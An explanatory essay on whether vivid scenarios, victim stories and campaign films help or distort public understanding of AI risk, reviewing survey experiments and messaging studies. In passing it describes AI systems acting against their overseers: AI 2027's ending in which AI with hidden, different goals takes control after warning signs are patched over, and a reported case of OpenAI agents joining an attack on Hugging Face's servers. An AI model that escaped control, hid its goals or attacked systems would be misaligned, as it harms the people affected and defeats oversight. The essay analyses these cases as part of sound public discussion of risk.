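# Whether vivid imagery and narratives help or hurt public understanding of AI risk

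## What vivid messages about AI risk are and how their effects are measured

A vivid message is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging, rather than abstract or statistical. People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use many vivid messages, including films, fictional scenarios about the future and news stories about a single person. Researchers, campaigners and journalists disagree about whether such messages help the public understand the risks or mislead it about them.

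The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots, which can do many kinds of task) into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, fake intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop the systems they have built. Systemic risks are effects on society, such as those on jobs and people's ability to make their own decisions.

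Public argument mostly divides AI risk differently, into present harms and existential risk. Present harms are already occurring or close at hand, such as job loss, deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, audio or video of real people) or danger to children. In October 2026, for example, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three lawsuits against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and alleged in one of them that the company's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of the risks Bengio and colleagues describe, such as a biological attack carried out with AI's help, don't fit neatly into either category.

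### Five messages, from one sentence to one victim

The plainest warnings about AI risk state the danger without imagery or a story. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence, in which the signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should rank among the world's priorities, as pandemics and nuclear war do. The Center, a nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center explained that it kept the statement short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted everyone to know how many experts took those risks seriously.

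Readers of the AI extinction statement learn that important people are worried, but not how AI could kill everyone, how probable that is or what anybody should do about it. Only the comparison with a pandemic or a nuclear war is easy to picture. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, extended the comparison, likening the moment to the years before the atomic bomb. The Center also wrote in the release that the world must address the harms people already feel.

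Other warnings include the detail that the statement lacks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company called OpenBrain through several years of AI development to two alternative endings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that if anyone uses anything like present techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, every person on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are exaggerating for effect. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is behind the campaign film *Do not accept* (2026), whose website presents the AI race as a list of terms that companies have accepted on the public's behalf.

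A news story about one victim is much smaller in scale. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes how police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She was accused of bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her bank records placed her in Tennessee, and found that she had lost her home and her car. These details come from her $10 million lawsuit.

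A narrative is an account of connected events that happen to someone, true or invented. Lipps's story and *AI 2027* are narratives, while the 2023 sentence is not. A scenario is a narrative about a possible future, offered as a way to think about what could happen. Readers can easily mistake a scenario for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the aim was to write a story as plausible as that much detail allowed.

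An iconic image is a picture that has come to stand for a whole issue, as the polar bear does for climate change. A fear appeal tries to persuade by showing a threat that will follow if the audience does not act. Efficacy information tells people that an action works and that they can take it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a fear appeal and some efficacy information, since they describe the threat and then explain what it would take for humanity to survive. Efficacy information also has to tell individual readers that they can do some of this themselves.

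Psychological distance is how far away a risk feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. Lipps's arrest feels close to an American reader in all four ways, because it actually happened, recently, in the United States, to an ordinary person. Extinction feels far away in most of them. A writer can make a risk feel closer without changing the risk itself, for instance by naming a year, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did.

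One message can fit several of these terms. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is vivid, contains a scenario and works as a fear appeal, so if it persuaded readers in an experiment, the result would not show which of those features persuaded them.

### What a message can change

When researchers ask whether a message "worked", they may have any of six outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher might measure it |
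|---|---|---|
| Attention | People notice the message, stay with it and remember it | Clicks, minutes watched, recall a day later |
| Concern | How worried people say they are | "How worried are you about AI?", from 1 to 7 |
| Judged likelihood | How probable people think an outcome is | "What is the chance, in percent, that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100?" |
| Knowledge | Whether what people believe is correct | True-or-false questions; asking people to explain how a harm comes about |
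| Policy support | Whether people favour a law or rule | "Should companies have to let outsiders test their models before release?" |
| Action | What people do | Signing, donating, writing to a representative |

Salience, as pollsters use the term, is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. A person can be very worried about AI and still rank it below food prices.

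These outcomes often change independently. A film can hold an audience for two minutes and leave nobody more worried. People can become more worried about an event without thinking it any more probable, because they have only been reminded how bad it would be. In *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a viewer made a similar complaint about MIRI's film. The viewer thought an emotional appeal was a good idea, but argued that the film attaches its emotion to human extinction, which almost everyone already thinks is bad, and then asks people to oppose superintelligence without defining it or linking it to extinction. Another commenter thought the film was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies. If so, the film could win signatures from people who understand the danger no better than before, because distrust alone can increase policy support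 and action.

Lipps's case shows the gap between concern and knowledge. A reader could easily come away thinking that "AI put a grandmother in jail". According to her lawsuit, facial recognition software matched her social media photo to the picture on a fake ID that the thief had used, and an investigator in a neighbouring police department treated the match as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then asked for an arrest warrant without, she alleges, a thorough investigation. The woman in the bank's footage had a different build, different features and different tattoos. For part of Lipps's time in a Tennessee jail, the authorities there were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. These details don't make what happened to her less bad, but they make the lesson largely about police who did not check a machine's suggestion. A single case also can't show how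 often such arrests happen.

Understanding AI risk means having accurate beliefs about what could go wrong, how it would happen, how likely it is and what could be done. The knowledge row of the table comes closest to this, but many knowledge tests only check whether people remember facts from the message they just read, which requires much less than understanding.

It is hard to judge the accuracy of people's beliefs about how likely some AI risks are. Researchers can mark an answer about deepfake scams as right or wrong because such scams are on record, but they can't do that for the chance of extinction. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks with documented harms from others that are more uncertain but could be severe, and for the uncertain kind there is no agreed number to mark against. If a message raises people's average estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 to 15 percent, nobody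 can tell from the increase alone whether their beliefs became more or less accurate. Researchers can check whether people can explain how the harm would happen and whether they know that experts disagree about it.

### How researchers measure the change

The standard tool is the survey experiment, a survey that shows randomly assigned groups different messages and compares their answers. For example, a researcher might randomly assign 2,000 people to watch a film about either AI risk or gardening, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally anxious, educated and interested in technology at the start, so if the group that watched the AI film ends up more worried, the film is the likely reason.

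Comparing a vivid film about AI risk with a gardening film tests whether the film has any effect. To test whether vividness adds to that effect, the researcher has to give the second group the same facts in plain prose. Comparing *AI 2027* with the 2023 statement wouldn't isolate the effect of vividness, because they also differ in length, claims and who stands behind them.

A before-and-after survey without a control group is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. The researcher asks people how worried they are, shows them the film and asks again. Any rise might come from the film, from people guessing what the researcher hopes to hear, or from the first round of questions setting them thinking. If days pass between the two rounds, the news can also affect the answers. On 26 August 2026, for example, Reuters reported that some 700 OpenAI software agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face,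 a company that hosts AI models, a story that the *Do not accept* campaign now cites. If the two rounds had fallen on either side of that date, some of the alarm caused by the news would have been mistaken for an effect of the film. People who choose to watch a film about AI risk are also probably readier to worry about it than people who don't.

Suppose average concern among viewers of a film about AI risk rises from 4.0 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, a gain of 0.6. If a control group that watched a gardening film rose from 4.0 to 4.4 over the same days, the AI risk film accounts for only 0.2 of that gain.

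Different surveys use different scales, so researchers convert such gaps into an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a gap of 0.45 points gives *d* = 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3. In the gardening example, the apparent effect of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.13 after accounting for the control group.

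When an effect is *d* = 0.3 and answers follow a bell curve, about 62 in 100 people who saw the message score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the message will be the more worried about 58 times in 100. So *d* = 0.3 is a real shift, but the two groups still overlap heavily, and it does not mean that the message changed 30 percent of minds.

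An effect size is more reliable when the study has more participants. Two groups of 50 people who saw exactly the same thing would differ by a *d* of 0.2 or more about one time in three by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, that would almost never happen. An effect size also applies only to the outcome measured. A *d* of 0.3 on concern, which most surveys record minutes after the message, is not an estimate of the effect on knowledge or on what people do a month later.

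### Three positions on vivid messages

Some people who warn about AI think vivid stories are necessary because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe and abstract warnings give the public nothing concrete to reason about. Others think only concrete present harms make the public care, so warnings should focus on jobs, deepfakes and children and leave out extinction. A third group thinks dramatic stories distort public understanding, either by planting false beliefs or, as a columnist argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), by drawing attention to possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias.

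## The case for vivid stories and scenarios

People who want more stories about AI risk usually begin by pointing to public indifference. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a writer who taught for nineteen years before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls apathy the enemy. Some people don't care how AI turns out, while others tell themselves they can't affect it or assume somebody competent is dealing with it.

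Some people can easily agree with a warning like the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction and then forget it, because it doesn't explain how the chatbot on their phone could lead to the end of humanity. Some supporters of stories add that films and novels probably did more than think tank reports to make people take nuclear war and asteroid strikes seriously. That may be right, but we can't know how seriously people would have taken these risks without the films and novels.

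Supporters claim that a story helps people understand a danger by showing how one event leads to the next, and that it makes them care by giving them someone to care about. A message could do either without the other, and the main experiment on AI stories measured only whether people cared.

### How *AI 2027* connects the steps

By 2025 there were already plenty of probability estimates, definitions and policy essays about AI that would outperform humans at everything. In the podcast interview *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo said he felt the lack of a "concrete story of how it's all supposed to come together". He and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* to fill that gap. They complain on its website that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

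In their story, AI helps to build better AI. In early 2026 the fictional company OpenBrain uses its own models to improve its methods 50 percent faster, so it makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without them. In early 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", a system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. Lifland explained in the interview that researchers never run some valuable experiments because the programming would take too long, and waste others because of bugs in the code. A superhuman coder would greatly reduce both problems. By the middle of 2027 AI does all of the company's AI research.

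Then OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI may not have the goals they tried to give it. In one ending they slow down, find the underlying fault and fix it. In the other they apply a patch that makes the signs go away, so they don't slow down, and they end up with systems that are smarter than they are and have different goals. In both endings the company and the US president spend 2028 deploying superintelligent AI throughout the army and the economy, partly because China is doing the same. In the bad ending people discover the problem only after putting the AI in charge of everything.

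Someone who has read this scenario can say which step they don't believe. They might think that faster programming would speed up research only a little, since experiments also need computing power, or that the staff would take the warning signs more seriously. Lifland said one purpose of the project was to let critics point to the part they think is wrong and explain why, so that the team can change its mind. Someone who reads only that AI might cause extinction can accept or reject the conclusion, but has no steps to argue about. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who interviewed them, had a similar complaint about "p(doom)", the habit of asking people for their probability that AI ends in disaster.

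Kokotajlo and Lifland also think that writing scenarios improves the writer's own beliefs. Kokotajlo described workshops in which participants spent a couple of hours writing out the next few decades of AI. Several listed the advances they expected soon, skipped fifteen years and then put superintelligence at the end. When they read it back, they saw that the gap made no sense. He gave the journalist Jasmine Sun another example in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. To work out what might happen in the stranger parts of 2027, his team ran war games in which people played the governments and companies. In one game, the players told their AIs to build a reliable lie detector, which none of the team had been thinking about before. The United States and China could then check whether each other's leaders were keeping to a treaty, and the president could test his own officials for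 loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

All of this happened to people who wrote or acted out scenarios, but the public mostly just reads them. The closest evidence on other people comes from *Speculative Model Risk in Healthcare AI* (2025), a user study in which participants discussed the possible harms of medical AI with the help of short stories about particular users. The stories led them to name harms more specific to the situation and to give more detailed and varied answers. But these participants also talked the stories through in structured discussions, unlike someone reading a website alone. The *AI 2027* team tried to get outsiders to do more than read by offering prizes for rival scenarios. Kokotajlo told Sun that about fifteen people entered and most of the entries were poor.

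It is not clear that the project was meant to persuade anybody. Its website gives predictive accuracy as the goal and describes the scenario as neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. In the interview with Sun, Kokotajlo said that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly, whereas he and his colleagues spent more than half a year of nearly full-time work trying to get theirs right. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people before the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

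Alexander described the aim a little differently in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the post announcing the scenario. He hoped it would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get people to be specific about why they disagreed. He also admitted that Kokotajlo's median date for when AI research would take off had moved to 2028 while they were writing, and that they kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested treating the story as a fast version of events, at about the 80th percentile. A reader who came away remembering "2027" had learned a date that several of the people behind the scenario thought was too early.

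Kokotajlo accepts that the format can mislead. He told Sun that events are extremely unlikely to unfold exactly as in the scenario, since every claim the writers add makes the whole less likely, even though a detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one. He wants people to write more scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. He was more worried that AI companies would quote *AI 2027* to investors, or use it to justify cutting corners on safety because a rival might get there first. He decided that the risk was worth taking, arguing that if a bus is heading for a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver will speed up.

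One advantage of a detailed scenario is that people can check it against what happens. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and Alexander reviewed its errors four years later. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he forecast hadn't arrived. Otherwise Alexander found it a basically reasonable history of the following years, though Kokotajlo wrote it before most people had talked to a chatbot. Nobody could check the 2023 extinction statement this way, because it makes no dated claims.

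### Giving the danger a victim

The identifiable victim effect is people's tendency to help one specific person more readily than a large anonymous group. Zhou (2026), in *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reviewed the research and traced the effect to quick emotional judgement rather than slower deliberate thought. Some psychologists have found that compassion starts to fade with as few as two victims. If so, extinction is an especially hard subject for campaigners, because it would have billions of victims and has had none so far.

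For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested whether the effect applies to AI, and her team described the results in a forum post, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through the online survey platform Prolific. The team asked participants how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading one short story. The stories dealt with risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. The team used two versions for each risk, one about an individual victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. ChatGPT produced the first drafts in June 2023, and the researchers edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent.

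Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose more after the stories about one victim than after the statistical ones. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. They tested how vivid people found the story and how far they felt the risk was under control. They coded the victim stories as 1 and the statistical ones as 2, so a negative number means that the statistical stories raised concern less.

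| Part of the difference in concern | Estimate (b) | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whole difference | −.06 | p = .016 |
| Through vividness | −.04 | interval from −.06 to −.03 |
| Through feeling that the risk is under control | .002 | interval from −.01 to .01 |
| Left over | −.02 | p = .422 |

So vividness accounts for about two thirds of the gap in concern, and the sense of control for almost none of it. But the gap is tiny. Even on a five-point scale, .06 of a point is 1.5 percent of the range. If the two groups were about the same size, a *p* of .016 with this many people implies an effect size of at most *d* = 0.11. With an effect of that size, about 54 in 100 people who read about a victim would be more concerned than the average person who read the statistics, compared with 50 in 100 if the type of story made no difference.

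Ward and colleagues' conclusion that vividness fully explains the advantage of the victim stories is too strong. The part of the advantage that vividness doesn't explain isn't statistically significant, but the estimate is uncertain enough that this part could be as large as the whole effect. They also measured vividness by asking people about the story they had just read. Readers who were worried by the story for some other reason might well have rated it as more vivid afterwards, and the analysis would have counted that as vividness causing worry.

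The post is also inconsistent about vividness. According to the text, people rated the victim stories as more vivid, but according to a figure caption, they rated them as less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because the negative estimate for vividness fits the text if vivid stories make people more concerned, and fits the caption only if they make people less concerned. One of the researchers told a commenter that the data and code are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so someone could check.

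The rise in concern after every story is weaker evidence than the difference between the two kinds of story, because the post describes no control group that read about something unrelated. The stories may not have caused all of the rise.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. This is the most interesting result for people who worry about extinction, because it suggests that a story can be compelling even if its victim doesn't exist yet. But it's only one story, and it differs from the others in more than being fictional, since dying from a nerve agent is very different from being misidentified by a camera. A chemical attack is also much less severe than extinction. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the finding applies to an AI takeover, and thought that very specific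 stories about one tend to backfire.

The stories are also from 2023. Since then, grieving parents have sued chatbot companies, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers. Someone who now reads a short story about a harmful chatbot may already know of a real case, and the 2023 stories don't show whether that would make the story stronger or redundant.

The effect that Ward's team set out to extend is in doubt. In its best-known demonstration, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to donate to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read statistics on hunger in Africa. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 1,004 people and found no difference. Their participants only said what they would give, and giving isn't the same as worrying about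 AI, so this doesn't refute Ward's result, but it does make a very small effect easier to believe than a large one.

Research on vividness in general has also failed to show the clear effect that some people expect. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies in 1982, found little sign that vivid information persuades better than dull information with the same content, and called the effect "elusive" in their title. Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola used the same word in the title of their 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, because those experiments had conflicting results.

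Ward's team ended by contrasting two ways of explaining why advanced AI is dangerous. One is a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to its cells. The other describes AIs that earn money, rent more computers and grow into a "population" of billions. The team recommended the second as easier to imagine. It may be, but none of their participants compared the two, and a population of billions is more like a statistic than an individual victim. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the strawberry example was meant to explain a technical problem to people already deep in the subject, not to alarm anyone. The same commenter thought it was reasonable to measure concern only if people were also learning something true. The researchers had said they weren't judging whether more concern is good, and mentioned the television series *Chernobyl*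 as a case where vividness may have gone too far and hurt nuclear power.

### The *Do not accept* campaign

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it had tried opinion pieces, podcasts and interviews, that it found it hard to measure which of them worked, and that it wanted to expand into books, videos and possibly film. By the end of 2025 it had published the book, and its priorities seemed to be changing. MIRI (2025) expected to produce less new material in 2026 and to spend more effort helping others raise the alarm with its existing material, though it also wanted to reach new audiences.

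In November 2026 MIRI released a film all the same, made with the creative agency Don't Panic. MIRI's chief executive, quoted by rcc, said that AI companies are racing to build superintelligence and that the public never agreed to the risks. The campaign was meant to let people see "what they're being signed up for" and say no. MIRI reportedly planned to show the film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York.

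The campaign makes AI risk vivid mainly through the idea of consent, rather than through a scenario or a victim. Almost everybody has clicked "accept" on terms they didn't read. Each term on the *Do not accept* website comes with evidence that visitors can open. The evidence for the term about AIs escaping human control is the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for the term about companies breaking their promises is a list that includes Anthropic, which committed in 2023 to pause development it couldn't make safe and dropped the commitment in 2026. Another term is that nobody understands how AI works, which the site explains by comparing AI training to animal breeding.

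The evidence is weakest for the most frightening claim, that AI "will very likely kill everyone". The first evidence listed for it is the 2023 extinction statement, which gives no probability. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could sign that statement but would not accept "very likely".

The film has to work on people who never open the website, but rcc complains that it never links superintelligence to extinction. rcc argues that an emotional appeal has to ask people to stop the same thing it has made them feel bad about, and compares the film to an advertisement that announces scientists are trying to kill you and gives a web address for the details. rcc also suspects that many viewers will think the film is about AI in general, because the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for it.

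Caleb Biddulph, the commenter who thought the film was fine, replied that plenty of people already know the link from films like *The Terminator*. Biddulph thought that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the argument later, and that AI safety already has plenty of material for people who like arguments. Another commenter, Seth Herd, added that in a society where people advertise whatever they care about, a lack of ads suggests that hardly anyone is worried. rcc disagreed about *The Terminator*, arguing that most people get their idea of AI from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about invented facts, and don't connect those with a killer robot.

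If viewers do fill the gap with *The Terminator*, they fill it with the wrong story. In that film a military computer starts a nuclear war and sends robots to hunt the survivors. In *AI 2027* people willingly hand over their factories and armies to AI systems that seem to be doing an excellent job. Someone who expects *The Terminator* may feel reassured as long as the machines are polite. So even if Biddulph is right that the link is familiar, MIRI would still have to correct it at some point.

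A survey experiment could test much of this cheaply by asking people who had and hadn't seen the film to explain how a superintelligence might kill everyone. rcc would presumably expect equally vague answers from both groups. Biddulph might expect the same and not mind, as long as the people who saw the film were more willing to sit through the argument afterwards, so that willingness would be worth measuring too.

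## The case for talking about present harms instead of extinction

Some campaigners who worry about extinction don't want to talk to the public about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could kill everyone but advise campaigns to open with jobs and children. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

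Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is mainly about politics. They point out that politicians respond to the public on issues with high salience and that AI has little, so lobbyists and officials decide most AI policy. In the United States in 2025, that favoured the AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want people to sign petitions and contact their representatives, not just tell pollsters that they are worried. The gap between worry and political priority remained in mid-2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues.

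Trippenbach and colleagues think that three years of warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the 2023 statement and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. This suggests that present harms may engage the public more, but people also search for whatever is in the news, and the researchers admit that search data is a limited and volatile measure of salience.

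### Three reasons extinction might not get through

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail, and all three come from research on other subjects.

The first argument for talking about present harms is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s, such reminders make people cling to their culture's values and their self-esteem. In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues had some municipal judges write about their own death before setting bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those judges set bail at about $455 on average, and the other judges at about $50. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then sets off the same defences, so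 most people dismiss it. They suspect that people in AI safety are unusual in being moved by such warnings, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with them.

This argument relies heavily on terror management theory. But in Many Labs 4, seventeen laboratories with about 1,550 participants repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and could not reproduce the effect. Defenders of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't clearly predict that people will dismiss a warning about AI. Someone who values human control over machines might hold that value more strongly after the warning and become angrier with AI companies. And in Tabi Ward's experiment on AI stories, the most compelling story was about a person killed by a nerve agent, although it described a stranger's death rather than the reader's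 own.

The second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. If something doubles every month, it is 4,096 times bigger after a year. Someone who imagines it growing by the same amount each month would guess 13 times bigger. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to guess less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth first didn't help. In 2020, Howard Kunreuther and Paul Slovic blamed the same difficulty for the failure to contain Covid-19, according to *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), a paper on chatbot safety.

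Exponential growth bias is the best established of the three, but it's less clear what it implies for messages. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to most people because its plot depends on exponential growth. But readers of a scenario don't have to work out where a year of compounding leads, because the writers tell them month by month. So the bias could equally be a reason to write scenarios. It also has little to do with some other catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

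The third is the self-reference effect. In 1977, Timothy Rogers, Nicholas Kuiper and William Kirker asked people how various adjectives looked or sounded, what they meant, or whether they described the person answering. People later remembered more of the words they had applied to themselves. In 1997, Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson pooled more than a hundred such studies and confirmed the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues take it to mean that people struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, and point out that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The idea is reasonable, but remembering a word better because you applied it to yourself is very different from ignoring a danger because you have never met it.

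Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have only inferred that these mechanisms operate for AI, without direct experimental evidence. A simpler explanation is that most people don't respond to warnings about extinction because they think it's unlikely, and the researchers cite polls to that effect. If that is the main obstacle, campaigners might do better to give people stronger reasons to believe the warnings than to change the subject.

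Campaigners who take their advice would also be using another bias, the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues write that Raine's death leads people to believe such deaths are more common than they may be, but they recommend stories like his however rare the harm, because the stories raise salience. This makes sense if the aim is to mobilise people, but it can leave them with less accurate beliefs about how likely the harm is.

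### The test of eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people across the United States to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

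The poll used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which makes people choose between options. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. When people rate messages from 1 to 10 instead, many give almost everything an 8, which makes the messages hard to tell apart.

The 1,063 people saw 63,780 messages in total (1,063 × 15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the survey.

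| Message | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,300 | 600 | (1,300 − 600) / 3,540 = 0.20 |
| B | 3,540 | 890 | 890 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 600 | 1,130 | (600 − 1,130) / 3,540 = −0.15 |

Scores run from −1, if everyone who saw the message picked it as worst, to 1, if everyone picked it as best. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. A score of zero therefore means that a message did as well as the typical message in the set, not that it had no effect on anyone.

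Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored very well, and the three messages on that theme varied less than those on any other. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

The abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", which overstates the results. The full text reports that it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Responses to other themes also varied by group. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents responded more strongly than others to weapons. The theme of children ranked second even among people without children.

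One message about mental health scored badly enough to pull down the average for its whole theme, which had only three messages. It was a very short first-person story whose speaker finds AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme averaged zero. The researchers concluded that messages about tangible risks worked better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling" or messages about how many other people are concerned.

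This result is weak evidence against the view that stories are the best way to explain AI risk, because a single sentence has hardly any room for a story. The stories in Ward's experiment had a victim and a sequence of events, and *AI 2027* is far longer. The therapist line also leaves out what happened to the speaker and what anyone should do about it.

### What the ranking can't show

The ranking shows which messages people prefer, but Trippenbach and colleagues want to know which ones would mobilise them. The study had no control group and did not measure what participants believed or did before and after reading a message. If all 18 messages had been useless, or all 18 excellent, MaxDiff would still have ranked one first and one last. People may also misjudge what would get them to sign something. A message can seem compelling because it repeats what they already think, which would favour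 messages about jobs at a time when many Americans were worried about the economy.

The study included enough people but far fewer messages. With about 3,540 showings per message, chance would rarely shift a message's score by much more than 0.02 if every answer were independent. The shift could be somewhat larger in practice because each person answered 15 questions. But three sentences about extinction can't represent everything someone could write about it, and the therapist line shows how much one sentence matters.

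The themes also differ in several ways at once. Job loss is a present harm, is easy to picture, affects people personally and already worries them, while extinction differs on every count. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to vary them separately, for instance by testing a plain and a vivid message on each theme. Trippenbach and colleagues did vary style within each theme, and found that theme mattered more than style. But with three messages per theme, they could try each style only about once on each theme.

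The middle of the ranking doesn't fit their explanation well either. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as strongly as AI takeover does, but messages about these weapons scored higher than messages about inequality and mental health, which are present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues think current security fears probably raised the weapons scores. If so, people will listen to a warning about mass death when they find the danger believable.

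### Why *The Day After* doesn't settle it

*The Day After* is an obvious counterexample to the claim that people can't engage with the end of the world. The film, broadcast on ABC in the United States in November 1983, follows people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war. About 100 million people watched it. Ronald Reagan, who saw it early, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Trippenbach and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote, and they themselves list the film among those that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public.

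People who favor talking about present harms answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983. Two cities had suffered nuclear attacks, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people in Europe and Asia remembered the bombing of their own cities in the Second World War. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could therefore use the self-reference effect, but campaigners against AI takeover have no comparable event to refer to.

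This argument only partly works. The film was made for American television, and few Americans had lived through an air raid. More than half of the population in 1983 had been born after the war. Most Americans knew from photographs, films and school what a bombed city looked like. So if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that this familiarity made the film work, much of it came from earlier vivid messages. Campaigners could try to build similar familiarity with AI risk, although it would take longer than one advertising campaign, and they would have nothing as bad as Hiroshima to photograph.

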